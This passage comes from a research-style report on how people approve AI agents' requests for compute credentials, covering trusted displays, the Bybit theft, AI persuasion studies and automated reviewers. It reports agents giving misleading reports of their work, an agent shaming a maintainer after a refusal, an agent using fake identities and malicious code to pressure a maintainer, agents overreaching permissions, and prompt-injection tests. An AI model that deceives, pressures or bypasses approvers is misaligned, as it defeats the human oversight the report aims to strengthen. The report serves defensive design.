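Some descriptions contained nothing that could have revealed the request was harmful. For three of the eight kinds of harmful request, no model caught a single case from the description. One harmful request had the same description as a harmless one, so nobody could have told them apart by reading more carefully. This limit applies to people as much as to models, because it comes from what the screen shows.

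The display also led to more false refusals. The models refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the display and none when shown the description. Many of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real messages and reports. The models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw does not explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

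No human took part, so the 98% doesn't measure how many harmful requests people would catch. The models made one decision at a time and had no colleagues waiting. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had all the relevant facts on the screen and still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The two studies used different requests, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much better models are than people at this job.

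### Trusted display, binding and single use

A trusted display ensures that the approver sees the real request. Binding ties the approval to one exact grant, so any change to the grant invalidates the approval. An approval process needs both, because even when an approver reads a request correctly, the system can then issue something else.

European payment rules offer a precedent. When someone authorises an online payment, the code must belong to the specific amount and payee that the person saw. If either changes, the code stops working. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents. Their system handles actions such as emails and payments, but it could be adapted to compute credentials as follows:

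1. The agent submits the grant it wants as structured data, with its explanation in a separate field.
2. Software that the agent cannot reach replaces the role with the full list of permissions it contains and puts the whole grant into a standard form.
3. The same software generates the approver's screen from that form. The agent's explanation appears in a box marked as unverified, or not at all.
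4. The software computes a hash of the grant, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the grant changes. If the approver agrees, their security key signs the hash along with a number that belongs to this approval alone.
5. Before issuing the credential, the issuing system computes the hash of what it is about to sign. If the two hashes differ, it refuses. If they match, it issues one credential and marks the approval as used.

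The last step makes the approval single-use, so the agent cannot use it again to get a second credential. An unused approval should also expire. Automatic renewal lets one approval produce many credentials, so the company could require a new approval for each renewal or show the approver the maximum total, such as 30 days and 184,320 GPU-hours.

Replacing the role's name with its permissions also matters for binding the approval to what was reviewed. If the approver signs only "training maintainer" and an administrator later adds permissions to that role, the old approval will cover permissions that nobody reviewed.

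Kodathala and colleagues used an automated proof tool to prove that, in their design, an action runs only if the approver agreed to exactly that action. The proof assumes that the approver decides from the verified part of the screen and not from the agent's explanation, that the page shows the same request it sends to the approver's device for signature, and that nobody else has registered a device in the approver's name. In their simulations, attempts to alter or reuse an approved request always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session and always failed against their design.

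Many existing tools lack this protection. The researchers examined software for building AI agents and could measure binding in eight cases. In four of them, what ran could differ from what the person had approved.

Binding is less useful for a compute credential than for a payment, because a payment happens once, exactly as approved, whereas a credential lets its holder start any number of jobs until it expires. The approver can know exactly what the agent is allowed to do for 72 hours without knowing what it will do. A company could reduce this uncertainty by tying the credential to one program, but the agent would then need a new approval whenever it fixed a bug.

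### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its executives approved a transaction that differed from the one shown on their screens. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept most of the money in a "cold" wallet, meant for secure storage, and periodically moved some to a "hot" wallet for daily business. According to Bybit (2025), the theft happened on 21 February during one of these scheduled transfers. The cold wallet required at least three people to sign. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve the transfer. Zhou was finishing work at home that night and signed what looked like a routine transaction. Half an hour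 later, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him the money was gone.

The executives used a web page run by another company, Safe, to review and sign transactions. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports the interim findings of Sygnia, a security firm Bybit hired to investigate. The attackers appear to have broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to plant altered code in the page. Bybit (2025) said on 27 February that its outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

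Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the signers approved. The altered page worked normally for everyone else. When Bybit's signers opened a transaction from this wallet, the page apparently displayed the intended transfer but sent their devices a different instruction to sign. That instruction handed control of the wallet to the attackers. Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) quotes Bybit's own description of the screen as "displaying the correct address while altering the underlying smart contract logic". (A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, and one of these controlled the wallet.)

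The wallet checked the signatures before it acted, and they were valid for the instruction it received. The theft therefore did not involve a forged signature or a change after signing. Each signature was bound to an exact instruction, but binding gives no protection when the display is false, and the signers couldn't see on the page which instruction they were signing.

Requiring three signers did not help either, because they all relied on the same page. In the earlier calculation of shared mistakes, their errors had a correlation close to 1. A company that wants a second approver to add protection should have that person view the grant through a separate system, such as the offline machine that signs the credential.

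The signers may have had one chance to notice the false instruction. People who sign such transactions typically confirm them on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key, and some of these devices can show parts of the instruction on their own screens. Rivas and colleagues do not know which devices Bybit's signers used, but they show that the genuine and false instructions would have looked similar, as long strings of unreadable characters. One field differed, but Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction with the same unusual setting in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the web page and did not check the transaction's contents carefully. That is probably right, though a careful check would have required knowledge that few executives have.

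Their main recommendation is a simpler wallet that can make only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, so that the device can describe each one in plain words. A computing centre could similarly offer a few standard grants. A "rerun" grant, for instance, might copy the original run's permissions but never include write access to shared checkpoints. The approver would have less to interpret, and anything outside the standard types would stand out.

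Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the altered code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft. Inspecting the page after that would have revealed nothing, but investigators found the code in copies that web browsers had saved. An AI developer that wants to investigate a bad approval should therefore record what the approver's screen showed, in a place that agents cannot change.

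By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss (Bybit, 2026). A company can at least revoke a compute credential, but doing so does not restore a checkpoint an agent has already overwritten.

The Bybit case also bears on a result from Kodathala and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit from showing the request on a separate phone instead of on the computer where the agent runs. But they didn't test what happens when that computer's display has been tampered with, which is when a second device should help. If agents controlled the cluster running an approval page, as they controlled a cluster at OpenAI in July 2026, nobody could trust the page.

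### What a truthful screen leaves to the approver

A truthful screen does not help an approver who does not read it. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command itself rather than a reassuring description, and 86% still approved it. Approvers will also become habituated to a trusted display that looks the same 40 times a day.

Even an approver who reads what is on the screen may give too much weight to the requester's explanation. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it appears. This approver let through 54% of attacks, both with the trusted display and with the agent's description alone. When the trusted display appeared without the explanation, the share fell to 5%. The simulation shows only what would happen if an approver behaved this way. The 15 language models did not, and their decisions hardly changed when the explanation was removed.

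Leaving out the explanation is harder for a compute request than for an email, because the approver has to know what the agent wants the GPUs for. Trusted software can supply part of the explanation. The scheduler's records would show whether the experiment really failed, how many GPUs it used and whether it could write to the shared checkpoints. The approver still has to judge the requester's claim that the experiment is worth repeating.

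Fuller screens also take time and effort. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took twice as long with the assembled consequences as with the short description, and workload ratings rose from 27 to 43 points on a standard questionnaire. At those speeds, 40 requests would take 22 minutes a day instead of 11. Real compute requests would take longer, but the invented company's approvers have time to read the fuller screens because they have up to 12 minutes for each request, while someone who approves hundreds of small actions a day does not. Even with its automated reviewer, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

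Refusing legitimate requests may be a bigger problem than the reading time. If the company's approvers refused legitimate requests as often as the volunteers did, the assembled screen would raise the number refused from about three a day to nearly six. The study is too small to establish that increase, and approvers who rarely see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer legitimate ones.

Refusals are disruptive partly because the approver's only options are "approve" and "refuse". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes approval tools with a third option, editing the request before approving it. The approver could remove the write access and the automatic renewal and grant the 256 GPUs for 72 hours. The experiment would start on time, and the approver would not have to accept a permission that nobody had justified.

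## What changes when the requester is a persuasive AI agent

An approver will strike the write access from the research agent's request only if they doubt that the rerun needs it. The agent writes the explanation, so it can answer that doubt before the approver raises it. The argument that an AI requester makes wrong approvals more likely has five premises:

1. The agent can persuade people.
2. It writes the justification that the approver reads.
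3. It knows the project better than the approver does.
4. It can choose when and how often to ask.
5. It might seek access that it should not have.

A wrong approval does not require all five premises. With only the second and third, an agent that honestly overestimates what it needs could get one without any skill at persuasion. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) report that the eight researchers they surveyed disagreed about how well AI persuasion would work, and that nobody has yet studied this threat systematically. The evidence for each premise therefore comes from other settings.

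### How persuasive AI is

Francesco Salvi and colleagues ran one of the first controlled comparisons of human and AI persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), 820 people debated online against another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the opponent's odds of agreeing with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in a debate between two people. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

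Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with right and wrong answers, which is closer to an approver's problem. Participants took a quiz while either a language model or a person with a financial incentive to succeed argued for one of the answers. The model persuaded participants more often than the people did, whether it argued for the correct answer or a wrong one.

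In some comparisons, AI is no more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results differed widely between studies and that context explained much of the difference.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of AI persuasion so far, a set of four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the policies, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions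 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

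AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. An approver who spent the full 12 minutes checking that many claims in a written justification would have less than 20 seconds for each. Limiting the length of an agent's explanation would be a simple precaution, but the experiment restricted speed as well as length, and the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections but hardly matters for credentials, because a 72-hour grant will already have expired if the approver has second thoughts a week later.

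### From changing an opinion to obtaining an approval

An approver can click "approve" without changing their opinion of anything. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's effect on people's opinions with its effect on their actions. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model about a real petition or, in the control group, about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

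The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from the ones that produced the most signatures. Packing the conversation with information worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who did.

If approvals work like petition signatures, the agent would mostly be prompting someone who is already inclined to agree. Many approvers are, because they want their colleagues' experiments to go ahead. The contests against debaters, which measured opinions, would then be a poor guide to how many approvals an agent could obtain. But signing a petition is a free choice with little at stake, whereas an approver's job includes refusing some requests.

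A smaller experiment, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), included a decision much more like a credential request. In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI assistant, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, a coding agent helping to build a website tried to get read and write access to the user's entire home directory. Across the scenarios, people's decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Unlike in Salvi's trial, personal information about the user did not clearly make the assistant more persuasive.

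The 65.4% includes people who would have made the same choice without manipulation, so it overstates the effect of persuasion. A second group provides a better measure. Its members received private warnings from another language model when it detected manipulation, and their decisions matched the hidden goal 30.4% of the time. In the home directory scenario, the warnings lowered the agent's success by 39 percentage points. The warnings also made people more reluctant to grant access that an honest agent needed, but most of those people offered narrower access, such as a single file, instead of refusing outright. The participants were volunteers in an imaginary situation, and professional approvers with a real cluster to protect would probably be more careful.

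In signal detection theory, persuasion could lower an approver's catch rate by making harmful requests seem less suspicious. The hypothetical approver with a sensitivity of 2 who treats a wrong approval as 100 times worse than a wrong refusal catches 44% of harmful requests. If persuasive explanations reduced the suspicion those requests arouse by half a standard deviation, the catch rate would fall to 26%. If they reduced it by a full standard deviation, the approver would catch one in eight.

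Those figures assume that only the harmful requests become more persuasive. If the agent argues equally well for every request, suspicion of harmless requests falls by the same amount, and an approver who learns to discount the agent's prose can return to 44% by lowering their threshold to match. Persuasive writing is therefore most dangerous when the agent argues harder for requests it shouldn't make, or when approvers aren't yet used to its writing. Nobody seems to have measured either effect on people who grant access.

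### Whether the agent's account is accurate

A trusted display can show what the grant contains, but the agent still supplies the reason for it. Language models often give their users an inaccurate account of their work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that something in the environment prevented them from completing properly. In one type of task, the answer was in a file that the agent had no working tool to read. GPT-4.1 did best, but in 27.5% of cases it still gave an answer without mentioning the problem. Kimi-k2 did worst, at 97.5%. When a download failed, some agents wrote a file of their own and treated it as the missing document.

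Newer models do better in calm conditions and much worse under temptation. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except that one added pressure (such as a deadline with a penalty), a reward, an opportunity to mislead unnoticed, or a conflict between goals. The averages below come from the paper's rates for each model.

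| Kind of task | Deceptive reports or actions without the added condition | With the added condition | Lowest and highest model with the added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% | 27% and 81% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% | 11% and 68% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31% | 87% | 48% and nearly 100% |

Xu and colleagues designed these conditions to tempt the models, so the rates do not measure how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. But the same temptations, such as deadlines, are common in requests for access. One of the "opportunity" tasks describes a system that checks only whether the attachments are complete and otherwise trusts the agent's word, and an approver who checks only whether a form is filled in creates the same opportunity.

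For instance, an error in the research agent's own code might have crashed the first run. If the agent leaves this out and asks for more processors, the approver will grant computing time that cannot fix the problem. Xu and colleagues found less deception in software tasks where running the code could expose it. A company can create a similar check by asking for reasons that someone can test against the scheduler's records.

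### Knowing more than the approver

The research agent has read the experiment's code and logs, while the approver may be seeing the project for the first time. There is only weak evidence that choosing approvers with more technical knowledge helps. In the contests between AI and human persuaders, AI's advantage was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the policy and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

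Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied how well people notice that an agent is misleading them. Each of the 303 participants worked with AI agents on three everyday or professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or finding a software library. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the information, memory or tools the agent relied on, as an outside attacker might. In one attack, they hid instructions in a CV to change how the agent ranked the candidates. Participants did not know the study was about security. Afterwards they answered questions about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

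Of the people who had seen only a general notice about risks at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had perceived something wrong. Only 2.7% could also describe correctly what had happened. The 8.6% may matter more for approvers, because a vague suspicion is enough reason to pause a request.

The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of people. They also count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, which would make sense if many people noticed an attack in one of their three tasks. When a more forceful alert interrupted the work and required a response, the share who perceived something rose to 25%, and 17.2% identified the attack.

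Technical experts did no better than other people. In the group with the general notice, those with advanced IT or coding expertise perceived something 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the rest. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that specialists judge the quality of an agent's output but trust the process behind it. Experts also did worse in the other two groups. However, the gaps are small enough to be chance, and the paper gives two different sizes for each group, so it is safer to conclude that expertise did not help than that it did harm.

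These participants had given an assistant a job and wanted it done. An approver's task is to judge the request, and people do better when they are asked to judge. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the shortest description. The 8.6% figure is a better guide to a researcher who works with an agent all day and then vouches for its request. Participants who had little trust in the agent's correctness during a task perceived an attack 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those with more trust. A colleague's assurance that the agent has always been reliable may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

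### Asking again after a refusal

An agent can resubmit a refused request at any hour and as often as the system allows, whereas a person refused twice may be too embarrassed to ask again. No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents pick moments when approvers are busy, so that part of the fourth premise is speculation. There is better evidence that some agents do not stop when a person refuses them.

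In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project was receiving many poor contributions from coding agents and had begun requiring that any new code involve a person who understood the change. A volunteer maintainer closed the proposal as a matter of routine. According to the maintainer's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then wrote and published an article attacking the maintainer's character. The maintainer saw this as an attempt to shame them into accepting the code.

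The maintainer believed that the agent had acted on its own, but at first did not know who owned it. The operator later came forward, and an agent that fights back on its operator's instructions is different from one that does so unprompted. Either way, the agent put pressure on a gatekeeper but did not win approval. A research agent inside a company may be unable to publish an article, but it could still complain to the approver's colleagues or manager, and an approver who expects this has a reason to give in.

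The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes a more elaborate attempt. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it.

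Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student with no role in the test, saw the proposed code and posted a warning. The agent insisted that the code was harmless and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer of the change. SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, confirmed that it was malicious and stood by his warning. The maintainer refused the change. Demir told Reuters that he had taken the agent for a human because "it was clearly lying to me" (NDTV, *AI Agent Lied To A Student*).

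Demir regained his confidence by testing the code, which settled what further argument could not have. Someone who approves a credential cannot safely test it first, so they depend more on records. The second account also worked like a false second approver. An issuing system should count an endorsement only after verifying that it came from a different person.

Neither case involved an agent talking a person into issuing compute access, and no well-known public case does. That is weak reassurance, since both attempts became public because somebody noticed them, and an approver who had been persuaded might never find out.

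Repeated requests are the easiest part of the problem to control. The issuing system can cap their number and send a reworded request back to the person who refused the original. The cap should apply to the project rather than to each agent, because a company may run hundreds of agents on the same work. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### Why an agent might seek access it should not have

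The fifth premise doesn't require an agent with a secret plan, because an agent can overreach simply by trying to finish its task. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, gives an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, which Vuppala describes as eagerness rather than an attack.

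An agent eagerly pursuing a task becomes deceptive when it gives people a false impression to get what it needs. The Mythos 5 agent did this without being told to deceive anyone, though AISI found that its aim was still to solve the challenge. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI could not say how far the agent understood that the people were real.

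An agent that is merely eager to finish its task will often explain honestly why it wants write access if the approver asks, and it may accept a narrower grant that is still enough for the task. A deceptive agent will give whatever answer seems likely to get the request approved. The approver sees only the request and usually cannot tell which kind of agent wrote it.

Training can make an agent misleading without anyone intending it. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After this kind of training, the model convinced more people but was not correct more often. People accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on questions about long texts and 18 points more often on programming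 problems. The invented company's approvers have a similar limit of at most 12 minutes per request.

Later work found a similar tension when persuasion was the explicit goal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an automated audit for 11 misleading tactics in models trained to persuade. The most common included false information, misrepresentation and impersonating an authority. Doctoral students who checked 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of the audit's classifications. The researchers also tried penalising these tactics during training.

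None of these experiments trained a model to ask for credentials. But a company that rewarded its research agent each time an approver granted a request would be repeating Wen's experiment, except that approval would give the agent access to the company's cluster. Companies should keep approval decisions out of their agents' training.

After the incident with the software project, AISI built a test with simulated internet access to look for the same behaviour. Levy and colleagues report that in this test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a propensity to deceive users similar to that of Mythos 5. A company's own research agents may run on unreleased models, so the people who approve their requests could encounter such behaviour before the public does.

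### Reasons to doubt that persuasion matters much

The system logs every request, so an agent that lies to an approver leaves evidence for investigators. But the log prevents a wrong approval only if the prospect of discovery changes the agent's behaviour. Discovery may also come too late. AISI's security team noticed the Mythos 5 agent's activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and the research agent's credential would last about that long.

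Approvers can also ask questions, which participants in most of the studies of AI-agent approvals could not do. This is an advantage if the approver can check the answers. But simply chatting with the agent turns a written request into a text conversation, the format in which AI beat champion debaters. It would be better to ask the person responsible for the experiment, or to ask the agent where in the scheduler's records to find the answer.

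Another objection is that the people in the persuasion trials differed from approvers. They were strangers to the persuader, did not know whether it was human, and had little to lose by changing their minds. An approver knows that the requester is an AI agent and may have seen it make mistakes. This should make the approver more sceptical, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make the messages less persuasive. Familiarity could also make the approver more trusting if the agent's previous requests were all sound.

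The strongest reason for doubt is that an agent may have an easier way in than persuading an approver. OpenAI's agents found signing-key material in July 2026 and did not need an approver, and Vuppala's assistant went directly to the permission settings. A developer whose agents can reach its keys should fix that before it addresses persuasion. But an agent can combine technical attacks with persuasion. According to SC World, the Mythos 5 agent pressed the maintainer to accept its code and also sent emails with malicious downloads to try to steal credentials that would have let it approve the code itself.

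## Letting software screen requests first

A program that only checks whether a request exceeds 300 GPUs is unaffected by a persuasive explanation, and it applies that limit to the fortieth request of the day exactly as it did to the first. Software could therefore settle the easy requests and leave the approver more time for the others. How much this helps depends on what the software can check and how the approver handles the remaining requests.

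### What rules, models and people can judge

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement for controlling AI agents. Rules that refuse run first and override everything else, rules that allow then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides whatever is left. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer versions of their coding agents in which an AI model takes over most of the person's part. The research agent's request for 256 GPUs and write access could pass through all three checks:

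1. Fixed rules compare the grant with written limits. One rule might refuse any agent write access to shared checkpoints. Another might grant any rerun that uses no more processors and no wider permissions than the original run.
2. If no rule settles the request, a model reads the grant, the experiment's code and the scheduler's records, and judges whether the permissions fit the task.
3. A person decides what remains.

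| Question about the request | Fixed rule | AI model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the GPUs, hours and renewals within the project's limits? | Exact answer | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Does the grant include permissions the failed run lacked? | Exact answer, if the records list them | Can usually tell | May overlook it on a busy day |
| Does the rerun need those permissions? | Cannot tell | Can often tell from the code and logs | Can often tell, given time and technical knowledge |
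| Is the experiment worth 18,432 GPU-hours? | Cannot tell | Can tell only if someone has written down the priorities | Can tell if they know the team's plans |

Models seem fairly good at matching permissions to a task. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared a model's choices with human labels on 60 records of workplace tasks. The model and the labels disagreed on 20 permissions, and a review attributed half of these to errors in the labels. Against the corrected labels, the model chose exactly the right set of permissions in 85% of cases. It rarely granted too much (0.2%) and more often granted too little (4.4%). The review seems to have covered only the disagreements, so any mistakes the model shared with the human labels would not have counted against it. The sample was small, and none of the tasks came from a requester trying to get more than it needed.

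### How far fixed limits go

A sandbox applies fixed limits to everything an agent does. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent work freely in chosen folders and connect to approved servers, and the agent asks the user only when it needs anything outside those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval.

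The equivalent at a cluster would be a standing allowance within which a project's agents can start jobs without a new request. An 84% cut in requests would leave the invented company's approvers with about six a day instead of 40. If all the harmful requests fell outside the allowance, one in 160 of the remaining requests would be harmful, up from one in 1,000. The hypothetical approver with a sensitivity of 2, who treats a wrong approval as 100 times worse than a wrong refusal, should then catch 78% of harmful requests instead of 44%, while wrongly refusing about as many requests per day as before. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining harmless requests are the unusual ones, which are harder to tell from harmful ones.

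People who find the limits inconvenient tend to widen them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had done the same. At a cluster, a rule that grants every request labelled "rerun" would also be too broad, since the agent writes the label. The rule should compare the grant itself with the original run, and the people who want faster approvals should not write it.

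### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's AI reviewer. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit its own project without review. A separate model checks other actions, first giving a quick verdict that is biased towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the model reasons through the case before deciding.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second step also let through some dangerous actions that the quick step had blocked, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. A reviewer of compute requests could make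 the same mistake by treating approval of the original experiment as approval of write access for the rerun.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue for a bad decision, and found that the reviewer was worse at catching oversteps when it saw them along with the agent's tool results. A compute reviewer built this way would compare the grant with what a human researcher had asked for, but there might be no human request to compare if another agent had assigned the work. Anthropic also runs the reviewer when one agent delegates to another, because the delegated task afterwards looks as if a user had authorised it.

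In the August 2026 study, the reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers had seen. It blocked 937 (89%), and its catch rate did not fall in long sessions. Anthropic then improved it with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

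Another of Anthropic's results is only weak evidence that its reviewer works. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the reviewer off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer, although that setting also keeps the agent in a sandbox.

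Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In one incident at Anthropic, the reviewer flagged commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

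Requests are harder to screen when the instructions are ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Anthropic's reviewer on tasks that deliberately left the agent's authority unclear. According to Yan, the benchmark showed that automated review missed some of the actions that went too far. "Rerun failed experiment" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify which permissions the agent may have.

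Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A grant that lets an agent overwrite shared checkpoints is closer to such a change than to an ordinary coding command. In its earlier article, Anthropic also called the software reviewer "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

### Whether a person catches what the software misses

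Anthropic's published counts can be used to test whether adding a person would have helped. The software blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people refused 6 that the software allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. The table applies these decisions to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that get through, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| People decide alone | 910 (86.4%) |
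| Software decides alone | 116 (11.0%) |
| A command runs only if both allow it | 110 (10.4%) |
| Software allows or flags, and people decide only what it flags | 916 (87.0%) |

Adding human review to the software reduced the misses from 116 to 110. If people and the software had made their mistakes independently, about 100 commands would have got past both (116 × 910 ÷ 1,053). People caught 5% of the commands that the software missed, where their help mattered most, and 15% of those it blocked. If every command were a separate case, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used, and one deceptive command shown to many testers could account for much of the overlap in misses.

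The likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both software and people. But nobody had told the testers to look for dangerous commands, let alone the kind software misses, so the counts show only that an inattentive person adds almost nothing to a good automated reviewer. An attentive person might add much more. If people had caught 45% of the 116, the rate Hossain and colleagues' volunteers achieved with a short description, 64 would have got through.

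Screening also makes people less likely to refuse the harmful requests that remain, because those requests are rarer. If software removed 89% of the invented company's harmful requests, only about one in 9,000 of the requests it passed would be harmful, or roughly one a year. Using the best threshold, the hypothetical approver would then catch only about 10% of those harmful requests, compared with 44% without screening.

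If the software also flagged 0.4% of harmless requests, as in Anthropic's internal test, the company would see about one flagged request a week, and nearly one in five of those would be harmful. People should find it much easier to stay alert when reviewing these. But the software has already stopped them, so a reviewer can correct false alarms or mistakenly approve harmful requests, but can't catch any that the software missed.

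The last row of the table is a worst case because it assumes that people would treat a flagged command like any other. Yan's experiment suggests they might not be much more careful with flagged commands. It compared three ways of supervising the same simulated agent, which overstepped its task in seven of 18 actions.

| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Oversteps blocked | Average time spent |
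|---|---|---|---|
| The person, on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which allows an action or refers it to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules the person wrote in advance | 10.9 | about 40% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The model referred all seven oversteps to the person, along with only three legitimate actions. People approved 46% of the oversteps. They saw the same neutral description of each action as the other groups, so a prompt that explained why the model had flagged the action might have worked better.

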